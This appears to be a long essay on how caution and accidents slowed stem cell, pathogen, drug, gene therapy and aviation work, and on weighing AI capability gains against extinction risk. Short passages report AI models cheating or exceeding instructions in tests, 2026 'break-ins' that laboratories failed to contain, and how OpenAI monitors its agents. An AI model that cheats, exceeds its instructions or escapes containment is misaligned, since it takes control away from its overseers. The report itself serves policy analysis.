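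## What caution and accidents have cost other fields

The history of scientific halts shows whether researchers stopped, but it provides little evidence of how much progress they lost. People who argue about AI regulation tend to assume they know how much caution slows progress. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that a regulator for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He expected long queues of models awaiting approval, and thought the delays would handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules, giving the example of restaurants, of which San Francisco still has more than 3,000.

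### Why simple comparisons mislead

Kahn's restaurant example shows that an industry can survive regulation, but not how much regulation limits its growth, because nobody knows how many restaurants San Francisco would have without it. Comparing a strictly regulated field with a lightly regulated one doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either. Governments regulate some fields because they are dangerous, and dangerous work is often slow and expensive anyway.

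One event can also lead to both stricter rules and more funding. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Congress then tightened the rules on anthrax research while funding for it rose, so comparing the field before and after 2001 mixes the two effects.

Another difficulty is that restricted work may move abroad. Suppose American and foreign laboratories each publish 100 papers a year on a subject, and a new American rule drives the work for ten of the American papers abroad. American laboratories now publish 90 papers and foreign ones 110, so American output is 18% below foreign output even though the world total is still 200.

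The benefits of caution are even harder to measure, because prevented accidents leave no record. Thalidomide is a rare exception. This sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve it because the company had not tested it adequately. Her refusal was only partly effective, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs as experiments. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. People know how much harm Kelsey prevented only because other countries sold the drug. If every country had refused it, she might now seem to have needlessly delayed a useful sedative.

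The best studies deal with some of these problems with a comparison group, such as a similar field or country that the rule did not affect. They measure the drawbacks of caution much better than its benefits.

### American stem cell research after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers usually destroy a human embryo to obtain them, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. His reasons were moral, but the policy is a useful test of how a funding limit affects a fast-moving field. The government had never funded this work before, so the policy didn't cut existing funding, but scientists had expected more generous terms under the previous administration.

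In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating those by American scientists from those by scientists elsewhere. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields took off in 1998, and American scientists had a similar share of the follow-up work in each until 2000. The policy did not affect RNA interference, and scientists could not easily switch between the two fields.

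The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how far American stem cell research fell behind foreign work in the field, then subtracts any similar change in RNA interference research. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both fields, such as the growth of science in Asia.

American follow-up research fell 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, relative to research abroad. The gap averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

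Research at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while research at other American institutions remained behind. Rich universities could replace federal money with private money. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and some of its scientists ran separate laboratories to keep this work apart from their federally funded research. American scientists who worked with foreign colleagues also did better. Their joint output fell in 2001 but not significantly after that.

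Uncertainty seems to have caused some of the decline. American research was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only in August of that year and papers typically appear six months to a year after a project starts. Furman and colleagues think the 2000 presidential election had left scientists unsure what the new government would allow. If so, a long argument about whether to restrict a field can slow research even before anyone imposes a rule.

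The estimate also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cells with other kinds of stem cell, the only significant American shortfall was in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less because many laboratories worked on both kinds, so the policy probably affected both. But this result could also mean that American stem cell science was losing ground for other reasons. Counting citations also misses any entirely new line of research that scientists might have started without the limits.

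### Anthrax and Ebola research under security laws

After the attacks of 2001, the United States passed two laws to keep dangerous microbes away from terrorists. The laws required laboratories to register, secure their samples and submit staff for background checks. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control. Morse (2015) reports their figures in *Pathogen Security*, and the last column is calculated from them.

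| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated microbe also became more expensive, so the laws cannot have caused the whole rise. If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend, the cost per paper rose 3.7 times more than expected for anthrax and 1.5 times more for Ebola.

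These figures probably overstate how much the rules raised costs. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research funded or the rising price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. A sudden increase in funding may also produce fewer papers per dollar, since new teams need buildings and training before they can publish. Costs rose most for anthrax research, possibly because anthrax was used in the attacks.

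Scientists published more papers a year on anthrax and Ebola after 2002 than before, and more institutions took part. New researchers joined, but many did not stay. American scientists worked less with foreign colleagues on anthrax, though not on Ebola. Research grew and efficiency fell steeply under the same laws, so critics and defenders of the laws could each pick the figure that suited them.

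In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of the scientists concerned said they had spent research money on security improvements. Even so, 93% of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these microbes.

The benefit of the laws is unclear. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and investigators confirmed one loss among 3,412 shipments, but there are no equivalent records from before the laws. Someone with modest training can also collect many of the listed microbes, including anthrax, from nature. Morse is fairly balanced, but he worked for the agency that ran the programme and helped design the first version of its rules.

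### New medicines after the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide led the US Congress to pass a law in 1962 that made companies prove a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the deadline by which the agency had to object to a drug. Applications became much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis, for example, submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

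Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, counting only chemicals never sold before, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of this fall was due to the 1962 drug law, he built a model from 1948 to 1962 data that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

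According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year that they would have wasted on ineffective drugs. He estimated that it also cost them $300–400 million through the loss of useful drugs and information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

Critics offered several other explanations for the fall:

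- Companies had already found the easier drugs in the 1950s and were running out of opportunities.
- Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, who would have been more careful without any new law.
- Scientists had developed better and more expensive safety tests, which companies would have used anyway to protect themselves.
- The missing drugs were mostly unimportant ones.

Peltzman had evidence against the last of these explanations. Expert ratings suggested that under 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962, so the law had not mainly removed useless products. But his model could not separate the law's effect from the other explanations, because he attributed any gap between its predictions and the actual number of new drugs to the law. In his data, the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model accounted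 for this fall and predicted a recovery, which never came. A reader who doubts that prediction could measure the fall to 16 from 27 instead, which would make it about 40% rather than Peltzman's 61%.

Britain offered a way to separate the explanations. It had suffered directly from thalidomide, and its companies drew on the same science, but it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared how many new drugs each country's companies discovered and introduced relative to their research spending in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

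| Period | New drugs per $100 million of research, United States | New drugs per $100 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

By the late 1960s, the productivity of drug research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More detailed calculations suggest it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3. That was more than a third of the total rise in cost, so Peltzman was right that the law had a large effect but wrong to blame it for the whole rise.

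British productivity then fell by more than half in the early 1970s, as Britain tightened its own rules, while American productivity fell by about a quarter. This supports the view that regulation matters, but the comparison rests on one other country and only two years of British data from before the American law. Grabowski and colleagues think their estimate may be too low, since Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules.

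None of these figures shows that the law was a mistake. Peltzman separately tried to weigh safety by comparing occasional disasters like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major cures. Seidman calls such an analysis necessarily "highly speculative" because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent or how long it would delay the cures.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Advocates of caution sometimes argue that it speeds up progress in the long run, because a serious accident can set back a whole field. They most often cite gene therapy, which treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus.

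Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, knowing it would not cure him. In September 1999 doctors gave him a high dose of a modified cold virus. It provoked a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later.

The FDA concluded that the researchers had broken the trial's rules. Gelsinger's blood ammonia was too high for him to qualify when he was treated. Earlier patients had suffered liver damage serious enough that the team should have stopped the trial and informed the agency. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The trial's leader, James Wilson, had a financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the research. In 2005 the university paid about half a million dollars to settle the government's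 claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human gene therapy trials at Wilson's institute, and the university later decided that the institute would run no more of them. Some other hospitals and companies also suspended trials. When the National Institutes of Health asked researchers using similar viruses about past problems, they disclosed 691 serious events. The rules required prompt reporting, but the researchers had promptly reported only 39 of these. Much of the field had apparently not shared information that might have prevented the death.

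The United States first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died. The treatment, Luxturna, restores some sight to people with a rare form of blindness. Most of the 18-year delay probably had causes other than haste.

Gene therapy was not close to success in 1999. Doctors had been testing it on patients since 1990 without producing an approved treatment. In 1995 an expert panel at the National Institutes of Health found no clear proof that any trial had helped patients, and urged researchers to return to basic science. Scientists working on Luxturna first restored sight to dogs in 2001, began human trials in 2007 and needed another ten years to win approval. The accident could most easily have caused delay in the six years between the dogs and the first patients, though safety studies would have taken up some of that time anyway. It may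 also have slowed later trials.

A European gene therapy begun at about the time of Gelsinger's death gives a rough comparison. In 2000, doctors in Milan began treating children who had almost no immune system, using a different kind of virus on cells outside the body. The treatment worked and had no fatal accident, but European regulators approved it only 16 years after it began, in 2016.

The Milan team may have lost time to a second setback. Doctors in Paris had cured several babies of a related disease, but in 2002 they found that the virus had caused leukaemia in one child by inserting itself near a gene linked to cancer. Five of the 20 children treated in Paris and London eventually developed leukaemia, and one died. In January 2003 the FDA suspended more than two dozen American trials. Unlike the Pennsylvania team, these doctors had not ignored obvious warnings. Scientists had known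 this could happen but thought it very unlikely, and following the rules more closely would not have corrected that estimate.

Caution would clearly have been faster for Wilson's institute, which could have stopped for a few months to investigate but instead lost its trials. The accident probably delayed the whole field by a few years at most. It also pushed researchers towards safer viruses, and Wilson's own laboratory discovered one that was later used in a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease.

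Caution can speed up a field even when it slows down the team that exercises it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that investigating a warning sign delays one team by six months, and that a death would delay that team and nine similar ones by two years each. If the team considers only its own progress, it should investigate if doing so lowers the chance of a death by more than 25 percentage points. If it counts the time all ten teams would lose, the threshold falls to 2.5 points.

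### How flying became safer as it grew

Commercial aviation shows that safety and rapid growth are compatible. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the worldwide risk of a passenger dying in an accident or attack on a flight.

| Period | One death for every |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million boardings |
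| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million boardings |

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. If flying had still been as dangerous as it was in 1968–77, about 13,000 of the 2019 passengers would have died. The industry would have struggled to grow so much with that many deaths, so safety probably helped it expand. But growth also paid for safer aircraft, and better engines and navigation both improved safety and lowered costs. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from caution.

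Aviation has frequent small failures to learn from. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so even a rare fault appears many times, usually without killing anyone. Engineers can then find a pattern and check whether a repair worked.

The aviation industry also learned to share what went wrong. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, because the crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the US government created one. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, and people who promptly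 report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports.

Countries put these lessons into practice through common standards. Under a 1944 treaty, they agree on minimum rules for aircraft and crews. When investigators find a dangerous fault, regulators can order every airline that flies the same aircraft to fix it.

Aviation's safety system still fails when a company is in a hurry and the regulator trusts it too much. Boeing developed the 737 MAX quickly to compete with a new Airbus, and added software that could push the nose down if a single sensor failed. After a crash in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. They let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia the following March, brought the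 death toll to 346. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion. The damage from haste is much clearer here than in gene therapy, because Boeing already had a working product and airlines waiting for it.

AI has frequent small failures to learn from. Laboratories run huge numbers of tests, and models often cheat or exceed their instructions without doing serious harm. But AI models change quickly, so the lessons don't stay useful for as long as they do in aviation, where a design remains in service for decades.

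AI developers share only some incident reports with one another. Anthropic found its models' break-ins because OpenAI had chosen to disclose break-ins by its own models. United and TWA lacked this kind of disclosure in 1974. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but engineers at one laboratory have no established confidential system for routinely learning of near misses at another.

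Common standards are the weakest of the three. Each laboratory largely writes its own safety framework and chooses its own tests, and no regulator can order every developer to fix a fault that one of them finds.

Two differences limit the comparison with aviation. A crash kills at most a few hundred people, and everyone else can learn from it, which might not be true of the worst AI accidents. Aviation has also grown mostly by adding flights and passengers. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor. Aviation shows that safety can improve while many more people use a fairly stable technology, but AI laboratories are trying to make each model far more capable than the last.

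### Size, duration and displacement

The restrictions studied had large measured effects, but none ended a field. In the worst cases, American stem cell research fell by more than half relative to research abroad, and regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. These restrictions may not be typical, since economists are more likely to study ones that seem to have done damage.

How long a rule's effects lasted depended largely on whether people could avoid it. The stem cell limits applied to only one source of funding, and researchers who could find another recovered within about six years. The drug law applied to everyone who wanted to sell drugs in the United States, however they were funded, and its effect on costs was still visible a decade later.

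Drug companies could still sell their drugs in other countries first. Grabowski and colleagues found that after 1962, a growing share of drugs discovered in America went on sale in Britain before America, or never reached American patients. The shift took years, partly because American law made it hard to export drugs that the FDA was still reviewing. In the meantime, Britain also received fewer new American drugs, so American caution slowed innovation there too.

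A limit on public money for AI research would probably resemble the stem cell policy. It would mostly affect university researchers and hardly affect frontier laboratories, which rely on private investors. A rule for every company selling in a large market would be more like the drug law, harder to avoid and more expensive, and companies might respond by releasing their models elsewhere first.

When a restriction pushes research to other countries, science as a whole loses less, but the restriction may also achieve less. American stem cell limits did not prevent the destruction of embryos in other countries. Similarly, if a rule moves the training of a dangerous AI model to another country, little research is lost, but the world is not much safer unless the people who take over the work are more careful.

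## The trade-off between capability gains and risk

Economists could measure the losses from the stem cell limits and the 1962 drug law only years later. AI developers have to decide in advance how much they will give up to make a system safer, and how much danger a more capable system would justify. Lowering a risk can take time, money or computing power, or make the system less capable. The sacrifice is sometimes large, but some safety work requires almost none or even improves the product.

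### What safety costs

OpenAI monitors its agents with lightweight detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. In August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If monitored work took up 40% of a laboratory's computing power, monitoring would therefore add 8% to the total.

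Growth in computing power soon makes up for an overhead of this size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate it grows by 20% in about seven weeks, so even monitoring everything would delay a laboratory by only about seven weeks. Moving research to more secure systems may have slowed OpenAI more. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August it still had a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold.

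Safety training can also make a model less capable, an effect researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. A model that solved 80 of 100 mathematics problems before the training and 74 afterwards would have a tax of six points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The greater the improvement in safety, the more general capability the model lost.

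Other training methods seem to avoid much of this loss. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that models can learn to refuse harmful requests without the usual loss of reasoning ability if developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic texts about well-behaved AI to a model's training data had only a marginal effect on general capability. Conversely, Li and colleagues found that training a model to reason step by step can severely damage its safety, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

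Published figures for the tax are hard to compare because researchers use the term for different losses. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) uses it to mean extra refusals. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, a "tax" of 11.5 percentage points. A model could refuse that many more sensitive questions without getting worse at mathematics.

Training a model on human feedback can improve its answers but weaken some of its other abilities. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The training also lowered scores on some standard tests, though the researchers reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original training. Customers cared more about the better answers than the test scores, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to adopt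 the technique. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test AI models, sensibly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

When safety and capability improve together, a company can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. To measure how far this is possible, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on various safety tests. The correlation between two rankings is 100% if they are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

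| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike | 33% |
| Calibration error | It knows how likely it is to be right | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31% |
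| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The average correlation between two capability tests was about 68%, so the safety tests in the first three rows were hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues found the same overlap in around half of the safety tests they examined. Developers would improve those scores anyway by building larger models, so safety researchers may achieve more by working on something else.

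The last two rows show a conflict between capability and safety. The more capable models agreed with their users more readily and contained more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Developers must address these problems because they will get worse as models grow.

How researchers measure a property can matter as much as which property they choose. The Brier score and calibration error are both common measures of calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. But the Brier score had a correlation of 96% with accuracy, compared with 20% for calibration error. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so a company could report a better score without improving its model's calibration.

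These correlations compare different models, so they don't show how much a particular safety technique reduces capability. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but a researcher might still find a way to raise them without making the model more capable. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The study is better evidence about how to read companies' claims than about how large the trade-off is.

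### How much risk is a gain worth?

When capability gains and safety really do conflict, someone has to decide how much danger a gain justifies. Economists approach this with utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone. In a hypothetical example, today's consumption (what a person can buy and use in a year) is set at 1, its utility at 6 and the utility of extinction at 0. An AI system in this example will either multiply everyone's consumption by ten or kill everyone.

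Suppose Ana's utility is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. Success would give her 6 + ln(10), or about 8.3. If the risk of extinction is p, the gamble's expected utility is (1 − p) × 8.3, which is more than the 6 she would have without it as long as p is below 28%. Ben's utility is 7 − 1/c, so success would give him 6.9, and he would accept a risk of up to 13%.

| Rise in consumption | Highest risk Ana accepts | Highest risk Ben accepts |
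|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.16% |
| Twofold | 10% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14% |

Ana and Ben would make almost the same choice about a small gain but very different choices about a huge one. Ben is more risk averse because extra consumption loses its value faster for him. If consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much as before to Ana but only a quarter as much to Ben. His utility can never exceed 7, so no gain in consumption would justify a risk of more than 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

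### Growth against extinction

The figure of 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in revised form in 2024. Jones starts from the value that Americans implicitly put on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year people use it. When a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the expected loss from another year of AI is 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so it is worth continuing. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the loss equals the gain.

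Someone with Ana's utility would stop using AI only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. Someone with Ben's would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 12% from the start, and both would refuse to use AI at all. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", but the example shows how a small disagreement about danger can reverse the decision.

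In his second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The first two rows correspond closely to Ana and Ben, and the third to someone more risk averse than either.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lifespans double | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and lifespans double |
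|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Ana) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Medium (Ben) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| High | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Ben's limit for unlimited consumption is half the 14% in the one-step example because people who refuse AI here still become richer, so they have more to lose. In the one-step example, refusing AI meant staying at today's consumption for ever.

Longer lives raise the amount of AI risk worth accepting far more than greater wealth does. Extra money adds little to the life of someone who is already rich, but another century of life can be as good as the first, so longer lives can directly offset a risk of death. A person who cares little about becoming richer may therefore still accept a large risk in exchange for better medicine.

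Jones's second model includes people who are not yet born, but gives them less weight the later they live. Giving them more weight lowers Ben's limit for unlimited consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, however, the same change raises his limit from 30% to 91%, because all those future people would live longer too. This result depends on the doubtful assumption that nothing else will ever lengthen lives. If ordinary medicine or a safer AI lengthened lives a century later, most future people would benefit without the risk.

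Jones acknowledges two other omissions. His models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. They also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden added this option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of Jones's work. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

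### Starting small in order to learn

Jones assumes that people know the size of the risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies what to do when society can learn about the risk over time. It concludes that industries should adopt a potentially harmful technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, and everyone learns after a year whether it is. If it is safe and every industry uses it, it brings a gain of 10 a year for two years. If it is dangerous, it brings no gain, and the industries that adopted it in the first year cannot go back. They lose 60 in total if every industry adopted it, and proportionately less if only some did.

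- Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4.
- Starting with a tenth of the economy, and extending it to the rest in the second year if it proves safe, is worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.6.

Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that faster progress is a reason for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Suppose the technology in the example doubles in productivity in its second year, bringing a gain of 20 that year or a possible loss of 120. Adopting it everywhere at once is now worth nothing, while starting small is worth 14.4. Most of the gain comes after people know whether the technology is safe, and an early mistake does twice as much damage.

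Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause will not adopt a transformative technology at the best pace on their own. According to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a single rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough to correct this.

This reasoning fits harms that people can observe and survive, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, but it is much less useful if the first clear evidence of danger is a catastrophe that nobody survives. It also concerns how widely people use a technology, whereas the break-ins of 2026 happened while laboratories were still testing their models.

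### When to launch

Nick Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, the source of the daily death toll in Ana and Ben's original choice, reaches the conclusions most favourable to launching early. Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive will otherwise die.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If p is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately would raise life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

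A person can accept the arithmetic and still reject the 97% figure. At a risk of 96%, everyone would almost certainly die at once, and only the small chance of an enormously long life keeps the average lifespan high. Bostrom later accounts for people valuing each extra year less as they gain more, but he assumes this effect is mild. Applied to the simple choice above, it would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93%. Jones's results suggest that stronger risk aversion could lower it much further.

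Bostrom also considers how long to delay a launch for safety research, since the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20% risk of death, research cuts the remaining risk by a quarter each year, and one person in 40 dies each year from other causes. Someone alive today would have an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. Their chance of living until a later launch and surviving it peaks at about 85% after three years, then falls. If the initial risk were only 5%, waiting even a year would lower their chances.

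The best wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom uses a constant rate of one in 40 a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. The actual rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is less than one in 120 a year, because most people have decades to live before their risk of death becomes high. With that rate, the best wait in this example is about seven years instead of three. Bostrom's optimal delays, often only months or a few years, may therefore be too short for the population as a whole, though not for people who are already old or ill.

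Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to develop the system quickly and then pause before releasing it widely. Researchers could learn much faster from the real system than from weaker ones, so a few months of study during the pause might be worth more than years of it beforehand. They could also wait longer if tests kept finding dangers. The plan requires laboratories to contain the system while they study it, which OpenAI and Anthropic failed to do with weaker models in 2026. It also requires a company to delay release when its new model is most valuable and its rivals may be close behind. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

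### People outside the calculation

Bostrom counts only people alive now. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that this would not be his view all things considered, but might form part of a more plausible one. Adding a modest number of future people can reverse the conclusion. In Ana and Ben's original choice, building at once led to 64 million fewer expected deaths than waiting five years, but added 3 percentage points of extinction risk. Waiting is better once Ana counts more than about 2.1 billion future people as fully as those alive today, which is about 16 years of births at the current rate.

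Some philosophers reply that people who never exist lose nothing, so their absence is not a harm in the way a death is. Someone who accepts this can still consider the wishes of living people, many of whom care about their grandchildren and humanity's survival.

The models also leave out consent. They add up gains and losses as if one person were choosing for everybody. Suppose the risk is 20%, and half the world's people have Ana's attitude to risk while the other half have Ben's. A tenfold rise in consumption would make the gamble worthwhile for Ana's half, but Ben's half would bear the same risk against their will. Normally the winners from a project can compensate the losers, but here they can't, because Ben would not accept a risk above 14% however much he received.

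Poorer people might be more willing to gamble. If Ben consumed half as much as he does now, he would accept a 26% risk for a tenfold rise in consumption, twice the risk he would accept today. This assumes he would get the increase. But a laboratory's owners will receive much of the profit if its system succeeds, while people everywhere share the danger, and no laboratory has asked them whether they accept it.

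Requiring everyone's agreement would not settle the matter either. A patient with a fatal disease might gladly accept the risk for the chance of a cure, and a ban would take that chance away without the patient's consent. A vote or a decision by elected governments would be fairer than leaving the choice to a company, but some people would still have to live with a risk they had rejected.

### When safer methods lead to faster work

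Better safety methods can reduce the danger without sacrificing the benefits, but developers may respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts the standard example, Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seat belts became compulsory, which cancelled part of the benefit.

Suppose each unit of speed adds 1 percentage point to a laboratory's risk of disaster, and its expected reward is its speed multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. Its best speed is 50, which gives an expected reward of 25 (50 × 50%), while speeds of 40 and 60 each give 24. A new method then halves the risk at every speed. If the laboratory stayed at 50, its risk would fall to 25%, but its best speed is now 100, where the risk is still 50% because the whole improvement has gone into speed. These risks are unrealistically high,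 but the example shows that the new method's effect on risk depends on whether the laboratory can speed up.

| Highest speed the laboratory can reach | Risk before the new method | Risk after the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 15% |
| 60 | 50% | 30% |
| 100 or more | 50% | 50% |

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which a company already working as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to a safer method, so the method reduces risk. A more careful company has been holding back, and a small improvement in safety may only encourage it to speed up. Safety methods may therefore help most at the least careful companies, provided those companies use them.

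In this model, total risk can rise only if the method works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. In most cases, compensation is likely to cancel part of the benefit.

*Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay, points out that safety work that outsiders add after a laboratory has fixed its plans simply makes the laboratory safer. The laboratory can compensate by taking more risk when it has a chance to respond, as it usually does before its next model.

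Competition usually makes the problem worse. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In such a race, a laboratory gains a lot by giving up a little safety for speed. People also seem to respond to their position in the race as well as to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race made more unsafe choices when they fell behind.

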